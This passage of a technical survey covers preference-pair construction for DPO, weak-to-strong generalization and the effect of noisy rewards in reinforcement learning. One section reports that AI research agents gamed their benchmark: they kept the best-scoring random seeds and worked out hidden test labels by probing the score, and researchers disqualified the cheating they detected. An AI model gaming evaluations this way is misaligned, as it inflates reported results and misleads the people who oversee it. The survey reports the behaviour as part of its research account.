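Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for logistic regression, where a model is a list of weights and its accuracy depends on the angle between these weights and the correct ones. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher. Let $u_0$, $u_c$ and $u_r$ be their errors, the parts of their weights (scaled to length 1) that are perpendicular to the correct ones. Preferring the stronger teacher's labels improves the student, at least at first, if

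$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle u_0,\;u_c-u_r\rangle$$

The left side grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student gets better. The right side is positive if the stronger teacher shares more of the student's errors than the weaker teacher does. The condition can hold even if both teachers are worse than the student. With thousands of features, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular to each other, so the right side is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that, for a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 features.

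The improvement can be very small. If all three models' errors are perpendicular, the student in this example can reach only 80.2%. If the two teachers share most of their errors, so that $u_c$ and $u_r$ have a cosine of 0.9, subtracting one from the other cancels much of the error, and the student can reach 81.6%. Shared errors are an advantage here, although they are the main problem in a panel of judges. This may be one reason two models from the same family make a useful pair.

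### How good the answers have to be

To find out how much quality matters, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rate samples of the answers from 1 to 5. The trained policy improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected answers grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

Better chosen answers led to larger gains until they reached about the policy's own level, after which further improvement added little. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 11.4 points less than the policy on the benchmarks, but its answers, paired with those of a 0.5-billion-parameter model, still raised the policy's average by 2.1 points. The gain was 6.2 points when the chosen answers came from the 3-billion-parameter model.

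Two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers, and a model with 14 or 32 billion parameters wrote the rejected ones. The probabilities of both answers fell during training, which DPO allows as long as the rejected answer's probability falls more. Geng and colleagues suggest that this teaches the policy to avoid good answers when both answers are much better than its own.

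A pair can also differ in the right direction on most qualities but in the wrong direction on one. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 57.6 on resistance to being tricked into unsafe answers, while the smaller Qwen model scored 71.1. After training on their answers, the policy's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts probably caused part of the drop.

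### How wide the margin should be

Studies disagree about which score margins are best for training. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, divided the UltraFeedback pairs into three bands by margin, the difference between the two scores in a pair, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each band. The wider the margin, the better the policy did on a benchmark scored by a language model. About half of all UltraFeedback pairs have a margin below one point.

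Pang and colleagues found that the policy did better when it learned from the wider pairs through DPO and then imitated the chosen answers from the narrow pairs than when they discarded the narrow pairs. If two answers are almost equally good, the label is weak evidence of which is better, but the chosen answer may still be worth imitating.

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the best pairs had high absolute scores and a moderate margin, 2 or 3 points on a scale from 0 to 9. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO on 30,000 pairs and tested it on six sets of benchmarks. They also found that the best prompts were those where different models' answers received similar scores. This counts against always pairing the best answer with the worst, because the widest margins come from prompts with widely spread scores.

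The three sets of margins aren't directly comparable. Pang and colleagues used scores that came with their dataset, and He and colleagues used scores from open models with 70 or 72 billion parameters. The 0.55-point margin from Geng and colleagues is an average over a whole dataset, and individual pairs may differ by much more or less.

When the margin is wide, the label is more likely to be right and the true difference between the answers is usually larger, as in the calculation for eight answers. But a wide margin can also mean that the policy would hardly ever write the rejected answer, in which case learning to avoid it changes little. All three studies suggest that near-ties make poor training pairs for DPO. Geng and colleagues found no further benefit above a certain gap, while Pang and colleagues found that the widest of their three bands worked best. The best width probably depends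 on how accurate the judge is and how close the answers are to what the policy writes.

### A good selector can build poor pairs

Best-of-$N$ selection uses only the judge's top-ranked answer, but a DPO pair also needs a rejected answer from further down the ranking. Two scoring rules can therefore pick the same best answer and still train the model differently.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows this with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that designs simplified engines. A design succeeds if it is feasible and meets a mass target. The judge scores the two requirements separately, and one of three rules combines the scores. The first adds them with equal weight. The second multiplies the feasibility score by 0.005, the value that worked best for selecting designs in a validation set. The third, the gate, discards designs that seem infeasible and ranks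 the rest by mass. Cieślak and Łubiński used each rule to build 4,000 pairs from the same designs.

| Rule | Share of the possible gain from selection | Success rate of the trained policy, single design | Success rate, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10% | 13.4% | 59.6% |
| Feasibility × 0.005 | 88% | 25.8% | 57.1% |
| Gate | 92% | 31.1% | 75.8% |

The second rule selected designs almost as well as the gate but trained a clearly worse policy. Its chosen and rejected designs differed a lot in mass and hardly at all in feasibility, so the policy learned little about feasibility. With equal weights, the pairs differed a lot in feasibility and hardly at all in mass. The gate's pairs differed in both, as did the pairs from a weight of 0.1, and the policy trained with that weight reached 77.0% with the best of 16. The gate chose the best of 16 for every policy, which may favour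 the policy trained on its pairs, but that policy also did better than the second rule's on single designs, which involve no selection.

The difference did not appear on school mathematics problems, which required a correct answer and a correct format. Almost all answers soon had the right format, so equal weights and the gate then produced pairs with nearly the same content. The trained policies solved 64.7% and 64.2% of the problems, respectively.

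Cieślak and Łubiński also ran a test, with a plan fixed in advance, in which three model families designed software for analysing heart recordings. For each family, they chose one weight for selection and another to make the pairs differ in both requirements. The second weight, their proposed remedy, didn't match the gate in any family. The selection weight came within 0.7 percentage points of the gate in all three, probably because it built 80 to 99.5% of the same pairs as the gate. Only one family gives much information, because the gate's policies in the other two did no better than a single fixed design that ignored the requirements. Still, the test shows that a good selector can build good pairs, and that making pairs differ in every requirement doesn't guarantee a good policy.

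He and colleagues found a similar mismatch between two judges. A reward model scored 94.3 on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.0. Yet pairs built from the Llama model's scores trained the better policy, by 1.4 points on average. When a scoring rule selects well but trains poorly, Cieślak and Łubiński recommend checking how many of its pairs match those of a second rule known to train well. If few do, they consider it safer to train on the second rule's pairs.

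## Students that outperform the judge that taught them

If a judge mislabels 30% of a dataset, a model that learns to copy the judge exactly will be right 70% of the time. Models trained on such labels often do better than that, even when the judge is a far less capable model. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization, where the judge is the weak teacher and the model it trains is the strong student.

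The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student taught by the teacher}-\text{teacher}}{\text{student taught with true labels}-\text{teacher}}$$

Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and the student would reach 90% if it learned from true labels. If the student reaches 75% with the teacher's labels, it has gained 5 of the possible 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's labels were as useful as true ones.

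PGR measures a student's gain over its teacher's level, not over its own level before training. A student that was already right 85% of the time and learned nothing from the labels would still have a PGR of 0.75. The difference between teacher and student can be large. Tao and Li used a tiny labeller to train policies up to 100 times its size, although they compared its labels with human ones and did not measure PGR.

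### A small teacher for GPT-4

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. The researchers trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to measure the best the large model could do. All the models were related to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest.

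The students nearly always beat their teachers, but by very different amounts. On 22 language datasets covering topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the PGR was above 0.2 even for the widest gaps between teacher and student, and often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers and could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size.

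The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, which is what a judge does. Here the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. At 0.1, a student with a 65% accurate teacher and a ceiling of 80% would reach only 66.5%. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of these reward models but did not train policies on them, so the experiment doesn't show how useful the weak judge or its student would be for training a policy.

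Changes to the training method raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on some tasks. One method adds a term to the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. On chess, training a series of models of intermediate size, each teaching the next larger one, helped, but this did not improve reward modelling. Reward modelling improved most when the student was first trained on the relevant text without labels, though the student still stayed far below its ceiling.

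### Errors the student cannot fit

A large student could reproduce all of its teacher's labels, including the wrong ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains why it often doesn't. In the paper's example, the teacher is a crude rule that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if the reverse is true, and gives no label otherwise.

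The rule mislabels a review such as "It's incredible that anyone paid to see this." A student whose only input is word counts can copy the rule perfectly by giving a large weight to each of the two words and ignoring the rest. It will then repeat all of the rule's errors and can only guess when a review contains neither word.

A student that represents the meaning of a review has a harder time copying the error. In its representation, the sarcastic review lies close to "It's horrible, and people paid to see this", which the rule labels correctly. If the student gives similar reviews the same label, it can't reproduce the wrong label without also mislabeling some reviews that the rule got right. When the rule labels most similar reviews correctly, the student fits the data best by disagreeing with the teacher where the teacher is wrong. Lang and colleagues call this pseudolabel correction.

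The noise models of learning theory do not cover this case. The rule always gives the same review the same label, so the flip rate is 0 for reviews it labels correctly and 1 for the rest. Even Massart noise requires a rate below one half on every example. Lang and colleagues replace that condition with one about neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same review. In effect, errors average out across examples that the student treats as similar.

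Suppose the student always gives neighbours the same label. Let $\alpha$ be the teacher's error rate on one class of examples, such as negative reviews, and $D$ the share of them on which student and teacher disagree. If $D$ is not too large, the student's error rate on that class is at most

$$D+\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}\,c\right)$$

The number $c$ measures how well the neighbourhoods connect correctly and wrongly labelled examples. Whenever a large enough set of examples that the student could get right makes up a share $s$ of the correctly labelled ones, its neighbours must include more than a share $cs$ of the wrongly labelled ones. With $c=0$, the bound is $D+\alpha$, which holds for any student and never guarantees an improvement.

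Lang and colleagues tested this on IMDb reviews with a simple classifier that used sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). They estimated $c$ by having language models paraphrase reviews.

| True class | $c$ | Teacher's error | Disagreement $D$ | Bound from the formula | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 9% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

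The error and disagreement figures are the worst from five training runs. The student corrected most of the teacher rule's errors on negative reviews. It made no net reduction in errors on positive reviews, where the neighbourhoods were less well connected and the rule was wrong much more often.

### Examples the teacher could not handle

The same student was wrong on at most 16% of negative and 29% of positive reviews that the rule had left unlabelled. A review that contains neither word still has paraphrases that contain one, and the rule labels most of those correctly. Lang and colleagues call this coverage expansion. It may be one reason Afzali and colleagues could train a good policy after discarding the 70% of pairs their small judges were least confident about.

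A student can also learn to use information that its teacher cannot. In a simulation in Oh, Song and Yun's *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), 40% of the examples contain an easy clue to the correct label, 30% a hard clue, and 30% both. The teacher, a linear network, can use only the easy clue. It correctly labels the 70% of examples that contain that clue and guesses on the rest, so its accuracy is about 85%. The student, a nonlinear network, learns what the hard clue means from the examples that contain both clues, which the teacher labels correctly. With 20,000 labelled examples, the student reached nearly perfect accuracy early in training.

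Something similar could happen with a judge that recognises only wrong final answers. If certain mistakes in reasoning usually lead to wrong answers, a capable student could learn to spot those mistakes, even in answers where the judge would have to guess.

### When disagreement is an improvement

In both explanations, the student improves by disagreeing with its teacher. The misfit inequality makes this precise. Charikar and colleagues proved a version for squared error in 2024, and Mulgund and Pabbaraju extended it in 2025 to a wider family of error measures called Bregman divergences. It has the form

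$$\text{student's error}\;\le\;\text{teacher's error}-\text{misfit}+\text{residual}$$

where the misfit is the average disagreement between student and teacher. For squared error, the two sides are equal if the residual is twice the average of

$$(\text{true score}-\text{student's score})\times(\text{teacher's score}-\text{student's score})$$

Suppose a teacher gives two answers scores of 8 and 6. The student cannot tell the answers apart, so it learns to give both a score of 7. The misfit is 1 in every case, but whether the student has improved depends on the true scores:

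| True scores | Teacher's squared error | Misfit | Residual | Student's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 7.5 and 6.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 and 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row the answers are equally good, so the difference between the teacher's scores was pure error. The student removes that difference and improves by the full misfit, but its scores are still too high by 2 on average, as the teacher's were. In the second row half the difference was real, and the residual exactly cancels the gain. In the third row the teacher was right, and the student has lost real information. Without true labels, a developer can measure the misfit but not the residual, so disagreement with the teacher alone doesn't show that a student has improved.

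*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the residual that applies on average over many possible teachers and students. For squared error, the residual is twice the student's typical error multiplied by its typical distance from the average of all the teachers that could have produced that student. If the student matches this average, the residual is zero and the student is sure to outperform its teacher, unless the two agree completely. As with a panel of judges, averaging removes only the errors that the teachers don't share.

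The average teacher is impossible to compute in practice, so Xu and colleagues approximated it by combining several teachers trained on separate parts of the data. Students taught by the combination had a lower test loss than those taught by one teacher. Their formula also favours students that make confident predictions, which may help explain why Burns and colleagues' confidence term worked.

They also designed a loss that makes better use of labels the teacher is unsure about. On one set of human preference pairs, a 14-billion-parameter student taught by a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher reached 69.2% accuracy with this loss, compared with 66.0% with the ordinary loss and 67.7% with the confidence term. On pairs about harmlessness, where the student was already right 96% of the time, the new loss made almost no difference.

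### A student no more capable than its teacher

In most explanations, the student has some advantage, such as a better representation or a training run that stops early. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can improve on its teacher without such an advantage. Their teacher and student are linear models with the same $p$ adjustable weights. Both use the same training rule, which picks the smallest weights that fit every training example exactly. The teacher learns from noisy true labels, and the student learns from $m$ new examples that the teacher has labelled.

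With $p$ or more examples, the teacher's labels determine all of the student's weights, and the student becomes an exact copy of the teacher. With fewer, the student recovers only part of the teacher's weights. It tends to keep more of the weights along directions in which the examples vary a lot. If noise makes up a larger share of what it loses than of what it keeps, the student can be better than the teacher. If the examples vary equally in all directions, the student loses the same share of knowledge and noise, and does not improve.

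Zeinalpour and Najafi calculated how many labels help when the variance of the $i$-th direction falls as $i^{-a}$. For very large models with $a$ between 1 and 2, labels help if their number is any fixed share of $p$ below 100%. If $a$ is between 2 and about 2.4, the share must also exceed a threshold, because a student with fewer labels loses too much of what the teacher learned. In their model, a student can therefore have too many teacher labels as well as too few. They cite a large 2025 study of language models in which adding teacher labels eventually removed the student's advantage.

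### When the student copies the errors

A student cannot correct the judge's errors if they are easy to learn, such as a preference for longer answers. Neighbouring examples don't help, because the judge makes the same mistake on all the long answers.

The students in the OpenAI experiments copied some of their teachers' errors. A perfect student would agree with its teacher as often as the teacher is right, but these students often agreed more than that. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold when people are the teachers. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they may find human errors easier to imitate than those of a small model.

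Students also copy more errors if they train for too long. In reward modelling with a large gap between teacher and student, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, so the student was not just memorising individual wrong labels. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 0.05 in reward modelling and 0.15 on the language datasets, but finding that peak requires true labels.

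In the simulation by Oh and colleagues, a student trained on 20,000 examples lost its early improvement when training continued until it fitted every label. Wrong labels probably gained influence once the student had fitted the correct ones, which is also why networks memorise random errors. With only 75 examples, the student memorised irrelevant details and never did much better than its teacher.

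On altered images of handwritten digits, the student was 1.4 percentage points worse than the teacher with 500 examples, 2.4 points better with 1,000 and 0.7 points better with 2,500. The student's results varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so they only weakly support the theory. In reinforcement learning, a policy that has overtaken its judge can copy the judge's errors and also search for new ones to exploit.

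A mismatch between the teacher's and the student's data can also remove the gain. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, use the example of telling cows from camels. Most photographs show cows on grass and camels in the desert, so a model may learn to rely on the background. Let $h_T$ be the share of photographs with an unusual background in the teacher's training data, $h_S$ the share in the student's, and $h$ the share in the test data. If the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the background adds errors in proportion to

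$$(h-h_T)^2\ \text{for the teacher},\qquad (h_S-h_T)^2\ \text{for the student}$$

Suppose unusual backgrounds appear in 40% of the teacher's photographs and 50% of the test photographs. A student whose data also contain 40% avoids error from the background entirely. If its data contain only 10%, the background adds nine times as much error for the student as for the teacher. The student can then perform worse than its teacher, even with unlimited labels.

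Tests on four image datasets were consistent with this. When the teachers had learned from data with few or no unusual examples, students gained most if their own data were just as unbalanced, and less as the data became more balanced. Balancing the student's data to make the student fairer might therefore reduce its advantage over the teacher. Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels, improved the results in 67 of 70 cases.

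A judge faces a similar mismatch if, for example, it learned from human comparisons with few confidently wrong answers and then labels answers from a policy that is often confidently wrong. But no one has tested whether the formula holds for language models in that situation.

### What automated researchers found

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues returned to the task on which the OpenAI students had done worst, choosing the better of two chat answers. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23.

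Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. They proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. After five days and a total of 800 hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000, they reached a PGR of 0.97.

The agents could not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions for the test examples as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. This let them tune their methods to the test set. In one case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers disqualified the cheating they detected. Even so, because the agents had unlimited queries, the score of 0.97 probably overstates how well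 the method would do on new data.

Results on other tasks are better evidence. The best method reached 0.94 when the student checked mathematical answers and 0.47 when it checked code, about twice as high as the best method tuned by people. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on what the student could do without training, and the student was much worse at checking code than mathematics.

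One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data, estimates the teacher's errors and corrects its labels before the student learns from them:

1. The untrained student compares the two answers using several prompts, with the answers in both orders. This gives a first estimate of the probability that answer A is better.
2. A statistical model estimates how often the teacher chooses A when A is better (the true positive rate) and when B is better (the false positive rate). Both rates can vary from pair to pair, depending for example on how confident the teacher is. The method finds the rates that best explain the teacher's labels, without using any true ones.
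3. Bayes' rule combines the student's estimate with the teacher's label to give a new probability for each pair.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. The method then repeats the process with the trained student's predictions.

Suppose the student gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. If the teacher chooses A in 60% of such pairs when A is better and 40% when B is better, the new probability that A is better is

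$$\frac{0.7\times0.4}{0.7\times0.4+0.3\times0.6}=0.61$$

so the method overrules the teacher. With rates of 90% and 10% the probability would be 0.21, and the teacher's choice would stand. If the two rates are equal, Youden's index is zero, the teacher's label carries no information, and the probability stays at 70%.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own preference data and training systems. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between the answers were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had prompted it to reply with only "A" or "B" straight away, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

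### How much the student already knew

Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies even more on the student's prior knowledge. Without using labels, it searches the student's activations for a pattern that distinguishes better answers from worse ones and stays consistent when the two answers swap places. The method then uses the teacher's labels to determine which end of the pattern means "better" and which examples to trust. After briefly training the student on the weak labels, it improves the student further by rewarding only confidence and consistency. Much of the gain therefore probably came from what the student already knew, but the published PGRs do not show how much.

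In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) report the missing figure, the student's score before training. They also tested a way to choose among weak labels with a trust function, a small network that uses the teacher's internal activations to estimate the probability that the teacher's label is correct. For multiple-choice questions, they trained it on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with known answers, and used it to select labels on five other benchmarks. About 98% of the selected labels were correct.

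The table shows average accuracy on the five benchmarks, in percent. All the trained students learned from the same number of examples.

| Student | Teacher | Student before training | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 43.1 | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.0 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
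| Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

By the usual definition, these students had a PGR of 0.69 to 0.81 before training on any weak labels. Training on randomly chosen weak labels added 0.02 to 0.23, and training on the selected ones added 0.19 to 0.29. Prior knowledge therefore accounted for 71 to 97% of the students' apparent gain over their teachers, and the weak labels accounted for the rest. Random weak labels barely helped OLMo2-13B, even though its PGR after training on them was 0.83.

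The labels mattered more on competition mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter student solved 10.9% of the problems before training, 19.6% after reinforcement learning with random weak labels, and 22.9% with true ones. Its teacher solved 4.3%, so the student's prior knowledge alone gives a performance gap recovered (PGR) of only 0.36, compared with 0.82 after training with the weak labels.

On chess puzzles, every model scored zero before training. After training on random weak labels from a teacher that solved 6.9% of the puzzles, the 14-billion-parameter student solved 38.1%, nearly as many as with true labels (39.9%). The labels may not have taught the student all of the chess knowledge behind this gain. Scores of exactly zero suggest that the untrained models did not know how to give their answers in the required form, so the labels may have helped the student use knowledge it already had.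 Burns and colleagues hoped for this effect when they proposed that a weak teacher need only bring out what a strong model knows.

The student solved 44.1% of the puzzles when trained on labels selected by the trust function, more than with true labels. The selection favoured easier puzzles as well as correct labels. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but used true labels, the student solved 43.6%, so the advantage came mainly from the choice of puzzles. The selection still depends on strong supervision, because the trust function needs true labels for a similar task, and it became less reliable when they applied it to a different kind of task.

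## Wrong rewards in reinforcement learning

Students in weak-to-strong experiments mostly learn from a fixed set of labels, but in reinforcement learning, a wrong reward also makes a wrong answer more likely to appear again. For judges that only accept or reject answers, Rad and colleagues worked out when these errors only slow learning and when they reverse it.

### The threshold at zero

Consider a single prompt that the policy answers wrongly with probability $w$. Youden's index is the difference between the rates at which the judge accepts correct and wrong answers:

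$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$$

The judge accepts a share $a$ of all answers, and its rewards of 1 and 0 have a standard deviation of $s$:

$$a=\text{TPR}\,(1-w)+\text{FPR}\,w=\text{TPR}-Jw,\qquad s=\sqrt{a(1-a)}$$

GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation. The average advantage is therefore

$$\frac{\text{TPR}-a}{s}=\frac{Jw}{s}\ \text{ for correct answers},\qquad \frac{\text{FPR}-a}{s}=-\frac{J(1-w)}{s}\ \text{ for wrong ones}$$

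and the gap between them is $J/s$.

To see what this does to $w$, suppose the policy computes it from an adjustable score $z$, with $w=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ increases the log-probability of a wrong answer at the rate $1-w$ and lowers that of a correct answer at the rate $w$. Weighting each effect by its advantage and by how often the policy gives that kind of answer, the average push on $z$ is

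$$w(1-w)\left(-\frac{J(1-w)}{s}\right)+(1-w)(-w)\,\frac{Jw}{s}=-\frac{J}{s}\,w(1-w)$$

A small change in $z$ changes $w$ by $w(1-w)$ times as much. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the share of wrong answers then changes over time $t$ at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ is positive as long as the policy gives both correct and wrong answers. If $J$ is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, the share stays where it is, apart from random drift. If $J$ is below zero, the share rises towards one. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate", because noise that leaves $J$ positive changes how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up.

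The slowdown grows as the policy improves. A judge that accepts 75% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones has a $J$ of 0.5. By the equation, the policy learns half as fast as it would with a perfect judge when half the answers are wrong, a third as fast when 10% are wrong, and a ninth as fast when 1% are wrong. When few answers are wrong, a perfect judge gives almost all of them the same reward, so dividing by the small standard deviation magnifies the few differences. The noisy judge's rewards stay spread out, so dividing by their standard deviation magnifies differences less. In the long run, the share of wrong answers shrinks in proportion to $1/t^2$ if the judge never rejects a correct answer, and $1/t$ if it sometimes does.

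The derivation assumes small updates and a judge that is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to the prompt. It also treats the two rates as constant, although they can change as the policy's answers change. If the policy never gives a correct answer, $w$ is 1 and no judge can improve the policy.

### The test on code generation

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on about 10,000 Python problems. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then randomly flipped the results with chosen probabilities. They trained for 1,410 steps with eight answers per prompt, repeated each setting five times, and measured how many of 594 new problems the model solved on its first attempt. Before training, the model solved 12.8%.

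| $J$ | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 90% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matched the prediction in every row. The evidence that noise affects only speed is weaker, because the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped. The effect in the last row is also much larger than expected for a $J$ so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that a declining policy writes longer answers, which hit the length limit and get no reward even when they would have been correct, so the true $J$ may have been lower than −0.1.

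Of the two judges with a $J$ of 0.3, the one that rejected many correct programs trained a better policy than the one that accepted many wrong ones. The equation predicts this when most answers are wrong, because the stricter judge's rewards have a smaller standard deviation. When 87% of answers are wrong, the strict judge's $J/s$ is 2.3 times the lenient judge's. With groups of eight, however, nearly three quarters of the strict judge's groups would contain no accepted answer and provide no training signal, which reduces the predicted advantage to a factor of about 1.25. Once more than half the answers are correct, the equation predicts faster learning with the lenient judge.

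Rad and colleagues trained without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With the penalty, the policy settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull back towards the starting model, and this point depends on $J$. Suppose the starting model is wrong half the time, and the penalty is just strong enough that a perfect judge would leave 7% wrong answers. A judge with 75% TPR and 25% FPR would then leave 18%, however long training continued. *Checking the Checkers* cites experiments with such a penalty and a fixed number of passes through the data, in which random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Some of that loss may come from leaving out GRPO's usual limit on update size.

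### Why accuracy can mislead

A judge's accuracy depends on how many of the answers are wrong:

$$\text{accuracy}=\text{TPR}\,(1-w)+(1-\text{FPR})\,w$$

Youden's index does not change with the share of correct answers, as long as the judge's acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers stay the same. The table compares a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones with a judge that rejects everything.

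| Share of wrong answers | Accuracy of the lenient judge ($J=0.3$) | Accuracy of the judge that rejects everything ($J=0$) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42.5% | 95% |
| 90% | 45% | 90% |
| 50% | 65% | 50% |
| 10% | 85% | 10% |

When 90% of the answers are wrong, the lenient judge is right less often than a coin toss, but training on its verdicts can still improve the policy. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 90 of the 100 correct ones and 540 of the 900 wrong ones, so 14% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 10% of all answers. A correct answer gets an average advantage of +0.56 and a wrong one −0.06, so training moves the policy towards correct answers nearly a fifth as fast as with a perfect judge. The judge that rejects everything gives all answers the same reward, so the policy learns nothing, even when 95% of the verdicts are right.

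In the phone experiment of Wang, Gu and colleagues, the two equally accurate judges had different values of $J$, 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.79 for Qwen. By that measure Qwen should have trained the better policy, but the two policies tied on the full set of tasks. This may be because GPT-5.2 accepted far fewer failures, which helps when most attempts fail. At a failure rate of 70%, $J/s$ in the equation is 1.68 for GPT-5.2 and 1.64 for Qwen, so the predicted speeds are almost the same. To compare judges for training, a developer needs to know each judge's two error rates and roughly how often the policy succeeds.

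### Large gains from random and incorrect rewards

Several studies have found that policies can learn from very noisy rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards for every answer to a chosen share of mathematics questions. With 40% of the questions flipped, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50% it did not learn, as the theory predicts when $J$ is zero. But an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The Qwen model's low starting score probably means it was not yet giving answers in a form the checker could read, so part of its gain may come from learning that form rather than from better mathematics.

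Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, studied random flips in more detail. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. Each time a problem came up, they reversed the test results for the whole group of answers with a fixed probability. Without noise, the model's average reward on held-out problems late in training was 0.890. It stayed within 1 percentage point of that at flip rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, but fell substantially at 40% and above. With only 90 held-out problems, losses of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

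Reversing a whole group negates every advantage in it. If that happens with probability $e$, the average advantage is $1-2e$ times the true one, so the average direction remains correct whenever $e$ is below one half. Flipping individual answers gives the same $J$ but did more harm. At a 10% flip rate, the best held-out reward was 0.864 with individual flips and 0.891 with whole-group flips, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs.

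The way GRPO scales rewards may explain the difference. If all eight answers in a group are correct, they receive equal rewards and the policy learns nothing from them. Reversing all eight rewards leaves them equal. Reversing only one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, although all eight answers are equally good. These false differences average out only over many groups.

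Rewards can apparently help even when they contain no information about correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised for mathematics. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points with correct rewards and by 21.4 points with random ones. The first version of the paper also reported a gain of 24.1 points from rewarding only answers that matched an incorrect label, and 13.8 points from rewarding answers for having the right format. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero and incorrect labels a $J$ of zero or less, so the theory predicts no improvement from either.

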